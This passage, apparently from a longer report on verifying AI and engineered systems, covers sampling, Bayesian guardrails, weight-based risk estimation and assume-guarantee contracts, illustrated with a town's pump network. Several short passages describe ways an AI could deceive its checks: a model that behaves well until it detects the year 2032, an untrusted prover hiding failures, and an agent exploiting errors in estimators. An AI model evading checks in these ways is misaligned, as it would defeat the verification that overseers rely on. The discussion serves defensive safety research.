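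A small proof can sometimes make the method work. If the engineers can prove that heavier demand never lowers the risk, they only need to simulate heavy demand in every hour. Because the proof handles the nondeterminism and the simulation handles chance, neither step requires enumerating the joint states.

Unlikely sensor readings multiply the work again, because only runs that match the readings count. If one run in a billion matches, getting 30,000 matching runs takes about 30 trillion runs in total.

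### Making failures more common

Importance sampling is the usual way to estimate the probability of rare failures. The tester simulates a changed model in which failures happen more often, then gives each run a weight to correct for the change. The weight is the run's probability in the original model divided by its probability in the changed one.

Suppose a network fails only if three independent pumps are all out of order, each with probability 0.01, so the true risk is one in a million. The tester raises each probability to 0.5, so that one run in eight ends in failure, and gives each failing run the weight (0.01/0.5)³, or 8 in a million. One eighth of 8 in a million is one in a million, which matches the true risk. About 700 runs give a typical error of 10 per cent, whereas ordinary simulation needs about 100 million for the same accuracy.

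The estimate can be far too low if the tester overlooks a way the system can fail. Suppose there is a one in 10,000 chance that a flood knocks out all the pumps, and the tester has left that probability unchanged. About 93 per cent of the time, no flood occurs in any of the 700 runs, and the estimate comes out near one in a million, although the true risk is about a hundred times higher. Because the runs agree well with one another, nothing in the results looks wrong.

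This makes importance sampling unsafe as evidence from an untrusted prover, which could choose a changed model that hides the worst failures. The checker can mix in ordinary runs, but these bound the probability of unforeseen failures only as tightly as the rule of three does. A proof that every failing history has a small weight would solve the problem, but because it has to cover all of them, it may be as hard to find and check as any other certificate.

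### Bounds when the model is still uncertain

Simulation requires a settled world model. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-wrote the 2024 paper on guaranteed-safe AI, has also studied what an AI can guarantee while several theories of the world still fit its data. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) argues that if one of these theories is right but nobody knows which, the safe course is to go by the one that predicts the most harm.

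The method gives each theory a weight, because treating all theories alike would forbid almost every action. Each theory starts with a prior weight, which Bayes' rule updates according to how well the theory predicts the data. A guardrail then blocks an action if the risk of harm exceeds a limit under any theory that is still plausible.

Bengio and colleagues prove two main kinds of bound. One applies when the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The guardrail can then use the theory with the highest product of weight and predicted harm. After enough observations, that theory will always predict at least as much harm as the true one. But the theorem doesn't include a figure for how much data is enough, so the town could never tell whether it had enough.

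The other bound allows for data that are not independent, which is more realistic because an AI's actions affect what it sees next. It rests on the same mathematics as the function V. One divided by the true theory's weight is a supermartingale, so on average it never rises. If the true theory has prior weight P, the chance that its weight ever falls below δP is therefore at most δ. The guardrail keeps each theory whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all the heavier ones. If α is smaller than δP, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every moment:

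true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory kept

This holds after any finite amount of data, but only if the true theory was among the candidates from the start. The guarantee also depends on P, which nobody knows. Suppose a theory's prior weight halves with each binary digit needed to write it down, and the true theory takes 1,000 digits. Then α must be below 10⁻³⁰² for 95 per cent confidence. The guardrail would keep an enormous number of far-fetched theories, some of which would probably predict disaster whatever the AI did.

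Even a toy experiment showed the difficulty. An agent chose repeatedly among ten options with unknown rewards, and the game "exploded" if a reward was too high. The 1,024 candidate theories had equal prior weight, so 95 per cent confidence required an α below about one in 20,000. The guardrail rejected almost every action when α was close to zero and allowed frequent explosions when α was close to one. Values in between did about as well as averaging the theories' predictions, a method that lacks this guarantee.

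A third party could quickly confirm that one theory predicts little harm from an action. To accept the bound, it would also have to know that no other theory with enough weight predicts more harm, which is a claim about the whole collection of theories. Bengio and colleagues say that approximating the set of theories to keep is much harder than approximating their weights. They suggest training neural networks to do the estimating, but then the networks' errors need a bound too, and the agent might learn to exploit those errors.

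### A bound on what training produces

In July 2026, Bengio published a different kind of guarantee with another team. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe an AI that only predicts, and a guardrail that withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the estimated odds of harm too much. The theorem concerns the risk that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose answers would cause too much harm despite the guardrail:

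Pr(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

If randomly initialised predictors are sorted into groups with similar training error, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share.

The paper argues that R is tiny because a dangerous predictor has to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. In its example, a chatbot gradually harms 100 users over 100 critical exchanges each, so the guardrail would have to make 10,000 errors in the same direction. If each error had a 1 per cent chance and the errors were independent, the probability of making them all would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper gives this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. C should be small because training never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers, and so never steers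 it towards the dangerous cases.

This example depends almost entirely on the errors being independent. One shared misconception about what harms people could produce all 10,000 errors at once. Such a misconception might raise the predictor's training error and so put it in a different group, but somebody would have to show that dangerous predictors are rare in that group too.

Anyone can check the theorem's proof, which takes only a few lines of algebra, but the premises are harder to check. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute C or R, and that tests on sampled predictors can refute the claim that R is small but can't establish it. The bound also measures harm by the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would assign given the same data, and leaves out harm from mistakes that result from inadequate data. For now the theorem is an argument for a training method,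 and an outside checker couldn't use it to approve a particular AI.

### Estimates from a network's weights

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, wants to estimate how often a neural network will fail catastrophically without first observing a failure in testing. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gave the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. Running the model on today's inputs would not reveal the problem, but examining its weights might.

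The Center's method relies on heuristic arguments, which resemble proofs but allow plausible assumptions that nobody has proved. The most important assumption is that things are independent until someone finds a reason to think otherwise. If three pumps are each out of order with probability 0.01, the first estimate of the probability that all three are out of order at once is one in a million. If an engineer then points out that they share a power cable, the estimate goes up. A later argument can't overturn a correct proof in this way.

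Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, applied the idea to simple networks with random weights. Their program starts with the distribution of possible inputs and works out, layer by layer, the averages of the network's internal values, how they vary together and, for more accuracy, some finer features of their distribution. It never runs the network on an input. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

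The program did especially well on rare events. With about as much arithmetic as 5,695 sample runs, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 to within 30 per cent. That many sample runs would usually produce no such event. The program still did better than every other method tested on events almost a hundred times rarer.

These are averages over random networks, and the method guarantees nothing about any single network. It also gets worse as networks get deeper. Most importantly, training creates structure that the program's assumptions leave out, and the AI systems anyone wants to certify are trained. In the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the team compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the step to trained networks to be much harder. The Center has since opened a contest for better algorithms, with at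 least $100,000 in prizes (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*), but it also uses random networks.

An outsider with the weights could repeat such an estimate with modest computation. That would confirm the arithmetic, but not that the estimate is close to the truth. The Center's computational no-coincidence conjecture bears on this gap. According to the conjecture, whenever a circuit has a certain kind of property that random circuits almost never have, some short piece of advice enables a fast program to recognise it. The program may wrongly accept a few circuits, up to 1 per cent of random ones in the original version. Without this allowance the conjecture would almost certainly be false, since some true claims have no short proof unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar, 2025)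 proposes a class of neural networks as a further case to study.

If the conjecture is true, there is a kind of evidence that is short and quick to check but not quite a proof. But nobody has proved the conjecture, and a hostile prover could pick its circuit from the 1 per cent.

Deliberate concealment is also why the Alignment Research Center doesn't expect finished weights to be enough. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by one of the Center's researchers, notes that most cryptographers think it possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn more from its code than from running it. Analysing the weights of a network scrambled this way would be hopeless in the worst case. The Center therefore plans to watch the whole training process and record each piece of structure as it forms. A third party would need the weights, that record, and some way to confirm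 that the record describes the actual training run.

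## Certifying a system part by part with assumptions and guarantees

Sampling avoids listing the joint states but gives up proof. Engineers can sometimes avoid the list and still have a proof by certifying each pump separately, then showing that the separate guarantees add up to one for the whole network. The checker's work then grows with the number of pumps instead of the number of combinations of their states, so checking forty pumps takes about twice as long as checking twenty. Dalrymple called building large models from small ones in this way the hard part of the plan. It is hard mostly because what happens to one pump can depend on the others. A proof about that pump therefore has to assume something about the others, and somebody has to prove the assumption.

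### The rule

An assume-guarantee contract describes how a component will behave as long as its surroundings behave in a stated way. For example, a booster pump keeps the pressure on a hill above 3 bar as long as the mains supply it with at least 2 bar. The computer scientist Amir Pnueli formulated this style of reasoning in the 1980s. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) states its basic rule for Moore machines, a simple model of a component. A Moore machine has a state, an output that depends only on the state, and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and an input.

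A contract for such a machine specifies a set of safe states, an assumption about the inputs and a guarantee about the outputs. For each component, the checker confirms two conditions:

- In every safe state, the output satisfies the guarantee.
- From every safe state, any input that satisfies the assumption leads to another safe state.

The checker then examines which components' outputs feed which components' inputs. It confirms that if all the outputs satisfy their guarantees, all the inputs satisfy their assumptions. This step uses only the contracts, not the components' inner workings. If every component starts in a safe state, the whole system stays safe forever.

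When each pump's contract relies on the other pump, this reasoning would be circular if the contracts didn't account for time. Suppose the engineers know only that pump 1 runs whenever pump 2 runs, and vice versa. Both statements are true if neither pump ever runs, so they don't prove that either pump runs.

The rule avoids this because, in each contract, an assumption about one hour implies a guarantee about the next. At hour 0 every component is safe, so every output satisfies its guarantee. By the wiring condition, every input then satisfies its assumption, so every component is safe at hour 1. The same steps lead from hour 1 to hour 2 and so on. If outputs could react to inputs instantly, two components could fail at the same moment without either breaking its contract, because each failure would violate the other component's assumption.

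### Twenty pumps, one at a time

The certificate for a single pump consisted of three inequalities and proved that the pump fails within 24 hours with probability at most 0.024. If twenty pumps don't affect one another, the checker can certify them all by checking 60 inequalities instead of 3.5 billion joint states. If the pumps are also identical, it can check three inequalities once and use the result for all twenty. Renewing the certificate is easier too, because when the engineers learn that pump 7 is less reliable than they thought, the checker rechecks three inequalities instead of a third of all joint states.

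The results are harder to combine. The probability that at least one pump fails is at most the sum of the separate bounds:

20 × 0.024 = 0.48

This holds however the failures are related. If the pumps fail independently, the bound falls to 1 − 0.976²⁰, or about 0.385, and the exact probability in the model is about 0.35.

For the town's question, independence matters far more. Suppose the network needs 14 of its twenty pumps, so that it fails only if seven or more fail on the same day. The separate bounds imply only that the average number of failed pumps on any day is at most 0.48, so the probability of seven or more failures is at most 0.48/7, or about 0.069. No calculation from these bounds alone can improve on this, because a fault that knocks out seven random pumps at once on about 6.9 per cent of days would satisfy all twenty contracts.

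If the pumps are independent, the probability that seven particular pumps all fail is at most 0.024⁷, or about 4.6 in a trillion. There are 77,520 ways to choose seven pumps out of twenty, so the network fails with probability at most 3.6 in 10 million. This bound is well within the town's limit of one in 10,000 and almost 200,000 times lower than the bound without independence. Given a succinct model, the checker can confirm independence by checking that no pump's rules refer to another pump.

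### One repair crew for all the pumps

Now suppose that a single crew looks after all twenty pumps. As long as no more than three are degraded, each degraded pump returns to working order with probability 0.45 per hour, as before. If four or more are degraded, the crew can't keep up and the probability drops to 0.15. Otherwise, the pumps still behave independently.

The engineers could avoid assumptions by using the lower rate throughout. A certificate with V = 0.24 for a degraded pump and c = 0.0024 then works, and the bound for one pump rises to 0.0576. For twenty pumps the bounds add up to 1.15, which is above 1 and so doesn't limit the probability that any pump fails.

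A contract can do better. It assumes that at most three pumps are degraded at once, and it guarantees that each pump fails within 24 hours with probability at most 0.024 and is degraded in any given hour with probability at most 0.02. The checker can confirm the second figure by induction. A working pump degrades with probability 0.01, and a degraded pump stays degraded with probability 0.5, so if the figure holds in one hour, the probability in the next is at most

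0.01 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.02

This is circular, because pumps are rarely degraded only if the crew keeps up, and the crew keeps up only if pumps are rarely degraded. Induction over time again resolves the circularity. Until the first hour in which four pumps are degraded, the pumps behave like twenty independent pumps with a crew each, so the probability that such an hour comes is the same as for independent pumps. There are 4,845 ways to choose four pumps, and in any given hour all four are degraded with probability at most 0.02⁴. Over 24 hours, the probability is therefore at most 0.019. Sharing a crew thus raises the bound on the probability of any pump failing from 0.48 to 0.48 + 0.019, or about 0.50.

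That increase matters little for this claim, but the network bound, which is the one the town cares about, also has to rise by 0.019, from 3.6 in 10 million to nearly 190 times the limit. The contract in effect counts every hour with four degraded pumps as a network failure, although the crew usually catches up.

The pessimistic certificate is the better choice for the network. With a bound of 0.0576 per pump, the probability of seven failures is at most 77,520 × 0.0576⁷, or 1.6 in 10,000, which is just over the limit. If the prover instead supplies a table for each pump, with a row for each combination of condition and hours left, the bound per pump falls to 0.0452 and the network bound to 3 in 100,000, so the town can accept the policy. The tables have 1,440 rows in total, about as many as a person could check with a calculator in a few days.

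The overstatement grew from about a quarter for one pump to a factor of more than five for seven pumps. Slack that hardly matters in a single component can determine whether the whole system passes. When contracts can fail, their failure probabilities also add up. If twenty contracts each had the same probability of breaking in any given hour, that probability would have to be below about one in five million to keep the total over 24 hours within one in 10,000.

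### Contracts with probabilities

*Assume-Guarantee Verification for Probabilistic Systems* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2010) presents the first fully automatic assume-guarantee method for models that combine probability with nondeterminism. In each contract, both the assumption and the guarantee have a probability attached.

In their example, a controller shuts down a device. It should send a warning first, but fails to do so with probability 0.2. The device always shuts down correctly if it gets the warning, and fails with probability 0.1 if it doesn't. The controller is therefore guaranteed to send the warning first with probability at least 0.8. Under this assumption, the device shuts down correctly with probability at least 0.98, because the probability of failure is at most 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02.

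To confirm the device's contract, a program checks whether any surroundings could satisfy the assumption and still make the device fail with probability above 0.02. This check is a linear program, so if no such surroundings exist, Farkas' lemma guarantees multipliers that prove this, and a small checker can verify them. The linear program contains the device and a short description of the assumption, but not the controller. This greatly reduces the computation if the assumption is much smaller than the controller it replaces.

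Kwiatkowska and colleagues also have a rule they call circular. The first component guarantees a property without any assumption, the second relies on that property to guarantee another, and the first then relies on the second's guarantee to give the final one. Because the chain starts from an unconditional guarantee, it needs no induction over time. Another rule multiplies the failure probabilities of components that share no actions, as in the calculation for seven independent pumps.

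They tested the method on two network protocols. In the consensus protocol, several computers use random choices to agree on a value, and an error means they haven't agreed by a certain round. In Zeroconf, a new device picks an address at random and sends probes to find out whether another device already has it. An error means the new device takes an address already in use or, in the timed version, isn't ready in time.

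| Problem (Kwiatkowska and colleagues) | Joint states | Time, whole system | Time, by parts | Probability of error, whole system | Bound on error, by parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus, medium | 150 million | 22 hours | 6 minutes | 0.0525 | 0.0525 |
| Consensus, large | 2 billion | out of memory | 8 minutes | unknown | 0.0006 |
| Zeroconf, 4 probes | 314,000 | 104 seconds | 22 seconds | 7 in 10 million | 3 in 10,000 |
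| Zeroconf, 8 probes | 1.9 million | 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 1 in a billion | 9 in a million |
| Zeroconf with a time limit | 2.3 million | 2 minutes | 7 minutes | 7 in 100,000 | 3 in 10,000 |

Dividing the consensus protocol into parts took far less work and lost no accuracy wherever the team could compare the results. For Zeroconf, the bounds were up to about 10,000 times too high. A gatekeeper using the town's limit would have rejected the version with four probes, even though its true probability of error is less than a hundredth of that limit. Working by parts was also slower with a time limit. People had to supply the assumptions in every case.

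### Jobs done one after another

The state counts of components that run in parallel multiply, while those of jobs done in sequence only add. If a repair crew visits ten pumping stations one after another and each visit has 50 states, the whole round has 500 states, rather than the 50¹⁰ it would have if the visits ran in parallel.

*Compositional Probabilistic Model Checking with String Diagrams of MDPs* (Watanabe, Eberhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that checks systems drawn as string diagrams, which are boxes joined by wires, with precise rules for combining them. Each box is a Markov decision process with entrances and exits, such as "pump repaired" and "crew called away". The program solves each box separately, then combines the solutions along the wires, including any loops.

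The best strategy for one box can depend on what comes later. For example, the crew can either patch a pump quickly or overhaul it, but an overhaul makes them more likely to run out of time for the next station. For each strategy that might still turn out best, the program therefore stores the probability of leaving by each exit and the expected reward collected on the way. The more such strategies a box has, the more the program has to store.

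On models with between 100 million and a billion states, the tool took 6 to 130 seconds. The model checker PRISM ran out of time after 20 minutes on two similar models. Much of the gain came from solving identical boxes only once. When Watanabe and colleagues disguised identical boxes as different ones, doubling the number the tool had to solve, it took about twice as long.

Dividing a model too finely can also make it slower to solve. One test involved sending 50 batches of 100 data packets each. PRISM took about a minute to solve the whole model, while the tool took one to three seconds when it treated each batch as a single box. The tool ran out of time when it split the batches into single states, because a batch has no clear inner structure to exploit.

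This works for a plan whose jobs run one after another, but not for twenty pumps running at once. Watanabe and colleagues don't cover parallel systems, and they expect that doing so would require recording much more about each component's interactions.

### An algebra of contracts for ARIA

Capucci and Myers, whose work ARIA funded, are trying to cover Moore machines, partially observed random processes, and systems that change continuously with one set of rules. Their framework gives the wiring between components its own contract, so a group of certified components becomes a single component with a contract, which engineers can wire into something larger.

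For continuous systems, a component's contract includes a Lyapunov function that must decrease over time unless external inputs are large. The component's margin is the guaranteed size of this decrease, and connecting components uses up some of it.

Hour-by-hour arithmetic shows the idea. Two reservoirs have deviations V₁ and V₂ from their normal levels. Each hour, a controller halves the deviation of its own reservoir, but a connecting pipe adds up to 0.3 times the other's deviation:

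next V₁ ≤ 0.5 V₁ + 0.3 V₂
next V₂ ≤ 0.5 V₂ + 0.3 V₁

Adding the two lines shows that V₁ + V₂ falls each hour to at most 0.8 times its previous value, so both reservoirs return to normal. The pipe adds up to 0.3, within the margin of 0.5. If a wider pipe added up to 0.6, the total could grow by 10 per cent an hour, and the certificate would fail.

A certificate for a power grid would need this structure. Suppose each generator halves its own deviation and passes 0.05 of it to each of eight neighbours. The connections then use up 0.4 of the 0.5 margin, whether the grid has 100 generators or 10,000. If the neighbours affect a generator only through one total, such as the power flowing in, each local inequality has about three variables in the simplest grid model. Kong and colleagues have already certified neural networks for systems of that size. But generators on a real grid are connected strongly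 enough to keep one another synchronised, which may leave no margin.

Capucci and Myers concentrate on the algebra and leave practical implementations to future work, so they don't measure how long checking takes or how loose the combined results are. Their safety contracts state that a component stays within its safe states, but don't give a probability bound, such as at most a one in 10,000 chance of leaving them. They expect to extend the theory to supermartingale certificates, which would provide such bounds. ARIA's programme has rules for combining contracts, but it still needs contracts that bound probabilities and a way to find them.

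### Finding the contracts

The calculation for the repair crew depended on a good assumption, which people often have to choose themselves. Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998), in *You assume, we guarantee*, hoped the method would help them with large verification problems, but soon found that its success "depends critically" on building suitable simplified models of the surroundings. Ghasemi, Sadraddini and Belta (2020), in *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, write that designing contracts, especially circular ones, is much harder than using ones already supplied.

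Programs can learn some assumptions. In *Learning to divide and conquer*, Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2008) use a standard learning algorithm that starts with a rough guess. Their method checks whether the component is safe under the guessed assumption. If it isn't, the assumption allows too much, and the algorithm tightens it. The method also checks whether the rest of the system satisfies the assumption. If it doesn't, the program has found either a real failure or a harmless behaviour that the assumption should have allowed. The algorithm uses each counterexample to make its next guess more precise.

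This is harder for probabilistic systems. An earlier learning method for them used an incomplete rule, so it could run for ever without an answer. Komuravelli, Păsăreanu and Clarke (2012) prove in *Learning Probabilistic Systems from Tree Samples* that learning an unknown probabilistic system from counterexamples is undecidable in general. Learning becomes possible, and their method always finishes, if the counterexamples are fragments of the system's actual behaviour, which the usual checks produce. Small assumptions would save the checker work, but requiring the smallest possible assumption at every step makes the problem undecidable again.

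Finding contracts is easy for some systems. Ghasemi and colleagues consider networks of linear systems with weak connections and bounded disturbances. They describe the contracts with adjustable numbers so that any blend of two working sets of contracts also works. A program can then start from a bad guess and improve it steadily without getting stuck, solving one small problem per component instead of a huge one for the whole network. They report that an earlier method for similar systems handled more than 1,000 variables, though it could fail if the first guess was poor. The neural certificates of Kong and colleagues reached only five variables, but they cover nonlinear dynamics and random disturbances, which these linear methods don't.

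AI components pose a further problem, because often nobody can write down exactly what they should do. Suppose a neural network looks at camera images and reports leaking pumps. There is no formal definition of an image of a leak, so engineers can't state a guarantee that the network detects leaks correctly. Sanjit Seshia, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and colleagues have proposed starting from the requirement on the whole system instead. Engineers first assume the network could report anything, then identify which reports could lead the system to violate its requirement, and require the network to avoid only those.

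The analysis might show that a missed leak matters only if the reservoir is low and the network misses the same leak three hours running. The network's contract can then be much weaker than "always recognise a leak". But the prover has to analyse the rest of the system for every possible sequence of reports, which is a large nondeterministic problem. Somebody must then show that the network meets the contract, and because the contract still refers to real leaks, the evidence will probably come from tests on sample images rather than proof.

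These difficulties mostly affect the prover. A contract that takes months to find may take a second to check, as with the pumps. Searching for contracts is therefore a good task for an untrusted AI, provided a small contract exists.

### How much decomposition has saved

The best-known test was discouraging. In *Breaking up is hard to do*, Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke (2008) tried every way of dividing each of a set of software systems into two parts to check its properties. They generated the assumptions automatically and used two verifiers, FLAVERS and LTSA. They then added copies of the repeated components to see whether working by parts could handle larger systems than analysing the whole. It could in only a few cases, and those systems were "only a few sizes larger" than the ones that could be analysed whole.

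Gains of that kind suggest that the method reduces the work without changing how fast it grows. If each added component triples the work, cutting the work by a factor of about 27 makes room for only three more components.

Another design might still give better results, though. Each system in the study had only two parts, compared with twenty in the pump calculation, so each part could still suffer from state explosion. The verifiers also had to use whatever assumptions the learning program produced, and an AI that understood the system might find much smaller ones. The systems didn't involve probabilities, so the study doesn't show how loose the bounds would become.

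In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Dardik and Kang (2025) got more encouraging results with human-written contracts. An inductive invariant is a statement that is true at the start, stays true after every possible step and implies safety. The set of safe states in a contract works the same way. Dardik and Kang look for a separate invariant for each component and combine them into an invariant for the whole system.

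The small case was two-phase commit, a protocol by which several databases agree whether to carry out or cancel a transaction. An automatic tool found an invariant for the whole protocol in 35 seconds. For the three components it took 52 seconds in total, or 30 if it worked on them in parallel. Decomposition therefore saved at most five seconds of waiting and added 17 seconds of total work.

The larger case was a protocol that MongoDB, a database company, uses to keep copies of its data consistent. The same tool failed on the whole protocol. By parts, it succeeded on one component out of three, and Dardik and Kang wrote the invariants for the other two by hand. They also wrote one for the whole protocol in order to compare the proofs:

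| MongoDB protocol (Dardik and Kang) | Steps in the machine-checked proof |
|---|---|
| Whole protocol | 1,686 |
| Set of committed requests | 61 |
| Servers' logs | 123 |
| Servers' roles and terms of office | 188 |
| Three components together | 372 |

The proofs by parts have about a fifth as many steps in total. This is better evidence about the checker's workload than the running times, because the checker has to read the proof. But the evidence comes from a single protocol, and people chose how to divide it and which contracts to use. The need for human work is less of an objection now that AI can help write long proofs, as it did for Keel.

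Checking a system part by part can also find faults that a check of the whole system would miss. Blundell, Giannakopoulou and Pasareanu (2005) used contracts to test a NASA system and found that one component didn't match its design, even though the system as a whole still had the required property. Such a fault could matter later, when somebody replaces another component and relies on the design.

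### When no small contract exists

Some true guarantees can't be proved with a given set of rules. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods* (2010) warns that circular rules need particular care. Patrick Maier proved in 2003 that circular rules that consider each component separately can't be both sound and complete. A gatekeeper that uses only sound rules of this kind will therefore reject some safe systems, whatever contracts the prover offers.

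This result doesn't apply to other forms of rule. Barringer, Giannakopoulou and Pasareanu (2003) give several rules that are both sound and complete for a common type of model without probabilities. But completeness doesn't guarantee small contracts, because the prover can always use a full description of the rest of the system as the assumption, and the checker then has to analyse the whole system. No rule can provide small, quickly checkable contracts for every true bound in a succinct model unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, since such contracts would be short certificates for those bounds.

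The less a component's behaviour depends on its surroundings, the smaller its contract can be. With the shared crew, each pump depended only on whether enough of the other nineteen were degraded to overload the crew. Now suppose that each pump's wear depends on the flow through each of the other pumps, and that the model distinguishes ten levels of flow. Each pump then has 10¹⁹ possible combinations of inputs. Separate certificates save no work unless the engineers can summarise these combinations in a few numbers without losing much accuracy.

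The computer scientist Leslie Lamport objected to dividing proofs this way in *Composition: A Way to Make Proofs Harder*, a paper for a 1997 symposium. He called the approach "rather silly" for systems of processes that run at the same time. For example, in a protocol that stops two pumps from drawing full power simultaneously, neither pump's program makes sense without the other's, so a contract for one has to describe most of what the other does. A single invariant for the pair is simpler. The MongoDB proofs show that this isn't true of every protocol, but the components in that case had separate jobs.

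Engineers can create such separation when they design a system. *Decomposing Formal Specifications Into Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Hierarchical System Design* (Filippidis, 2019) describes an algorithm that derives a contract for each component from the specification of the whole system. The algorithm removes variables that a component doesn't need, which simplifies the connections between components. Engineers then build each component to fit its contract, so they don't have to find contracts for components that already exist.

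The town could go further and divide its network into four zones of five pumps, with a separate crew for each zone and valves closing it off from the others. Each zone has only 243 joint states, so the tables for all four zones need 972 rows per hour. These tables fully account for how the pumps within a zone affect one another.

But a zone could no longer draw on pumps in the others. The network of twenty connected pumps could lose any six, whereas a separate zone of five that needs four working pumps can lose only one. With a bound of 0.024 per pump, the probability that some zone loses two or more pumps in a day is at most 4 × 10 × 0.024², or about 2.3 per cent, and the true figure is not much lower. The divided network would be easy to certify exactly but far too unreliable. The town would have to buy more pumps for each zone or install valves that open in an emergency, which would connect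 the zones again.

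## Coarser models and restricted model classes

The town could also keep its network whole and simplify the model. Proponents often suggest this when critics call detailed models intractable, since an AI doesn't have to be verified against a detailed model if a cruder one supports the same guarantee. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann gives the example of a model that predicts a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. Engineers can also use only kinds of model whose exact answers take little computation. Either way, the gatekeeper will block some safe actions, or the model will be unable to represent them.

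### When safety in a coarse model carries over

A sound overapproximation is a coarser model that allows everything the finer one allows. Gracia and Lahijanian (2025), in *Beyond Interval MDPs*, give a precise condition for systems with continuous states. They divide the states into regions. For each region and action, the coarse model has a set of probability distributions over the regions that can come next. It is sound if two conditions hold:

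- Every unsafe state lies in a region that counts as unsafe.
- For every state in a safe region and every action, the set contains the true probabilities of moving to each region.

Suppose the prover supplies a V with one value per region, and the checker confirms V's inequality for every distribution in each set. Every state of the finer model follows one of those distributions, so the inequality and the bound also hold in that model. If the policy takes different actions in different parts of a region, the checker has to test all of those actions.

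Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. Near the top are models proved to be sound abstractions of the laws of physics. The top level has no world model, so the guarantee must hold in every possible world. This is the coarsest option and takes no work to build, but the town could use it only to prove things about the AI's own outputs, such as that it never orders two pumps out of service at once.

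### Merging the conditions of a pump

For example, a pump might be good, worn, badly worn or failed. Each hour, a good pump becomes worn with probability 0.01, a worn pump becomes badly worn with probability 0.01, and a badly worn pump fails with probability 0.005. The crew returns a worn or badly worn pump to good condition with probability 0.5.

The prover supplies V = 0, 0.0002, 0.01 and 1 for the four conditions, with c = 0.000002. All the inequalities hold, so a good pump fails within 24 hours with probability at most 24 × 0.000002 = 0.000048, about half the town's limit of one in 10,000.

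To save work, the engineers merge "worn" and "badly worn" into "degraded". The true probability of failure in the next hour is 0 for some degraded pumps and 0.005 for others, so the coarse model records the interval from 0 to 0.005, and the proof has to use 0.005. The prover now needs V = 0.01 for a degraded pump and c = 0.0001, which gives a bound of 0.0024. A better certificate could lower the bound only to about 0.0021, the exact worst case in the coarse model. The engineers could go further and merge everything short of failure into one condition.

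| Conditions per pump | Joint states of twenty pumps | Certified risk for one pump | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.1 trillion | 0.000048 | accept |
| 3 | 3.5 billion | 0.0024 | refuse |
| 2 | 1 million | 0.12 | refuse |

Each merger makes the list for twenty pumps hundreds or thousands of times shorter and the certified risk for one pump 50 times higher. The policy and its true risk, about 0.00004, stay the same. A town with a risk limit of one in 100 could use the middle row and save most of the work. Coarse models therefore suit systems that are much safer than they need to be.

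The checker also has to confirm that the merged model is sound, which can take as much computation as merging saves. The merged state in which all twenty pumps are degraded represents about a million finer states. The checker can avoid going through them if each pump's interval follows from that pump's own rules, as it does here. If the intervals depended on how the pumps interact, the checker might have to go through the states that merging was meant to remove.

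### Splitting states where it matters

Engineers can let a program choose the regions through counterexample-guided refinement. The program starts with a very coarse model and tries to prove the bound. If it fails, it looks for a behaviour in the coarse model that breaks the bound and tests whether the finer model allows it. If the finer model does, the policy is unsafe. Otherwise, the program splits the region that made the false alarm possible and tries again.

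In a probabilistic model, the counterexample is usually a set of histories whose probabilities add up to more than the limit. For the merged pump, three histories are enough. In each, the pump degrades in one of the first three hours and fails in the next hour. Each has a probability of about 0.00005 in the coarse model. In the finer model, these histories are impossible, because a pump that has just degraded is only worn, and a worn pump can't fail in the next hour. The program therefore splits "degraded" back into two states, and the next proof succeeds.

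*Accelerating Policy Synthesis in Large-Scale MDPs via Hierarchical Adaptive Refinement* (2025) cites a refinement method for Markov decision processes that Kattenbelt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues published in 2010. The method treats the uncertainty from merging states as the choice of an extra player, who can either lower or raise the risk. This gives a lower and an upper bound on the risk, and a wide gap between them shows which merged states to split.

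An untrusted prover can do all this work, since the checker needs only the final model and its certificate. But some systems have no coarse model that is good enough, so refinement either reaches the full model or runs out of time.

### Intervals for continuous quantities

For a continuous quantity such as water pressure, the engineers need intervals that cover infinitely many states, and Gracia and Lahijanian describe a way to calculate them. The program divides the possible random disturbances into ranges with known probabilities. For each range, it finds every state the system could reach from any point in the current region. The lower bound on reaching a given region is the total probability of the ranges that always lead there, and the upper bound is the total probability of the ranges that can lead there.

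The paper's example shows how loose these intervals can be. With five equally likely ranges of disturbance, every range could lead to more than one region, so all the lower bounds were zero. The intervals therefore allowed a zero chance of reaching either of two particular regions, although the true chance of landing in one or the other is at least one in five. A proof has to cover such impossible behaviour, which inflates the calculated risk.

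One remedy is to add bounds on the probability of reaching groups of regions. Another is to give each group a fixed probability and leave open which of its members the system reaches. Gracia and Lahijanian prove that the second method never gives looser results than the first, and it avoids the linear programs that the first requires. A better choice of coarse model can therefore sometimes both improve accuracy and reduce computation.

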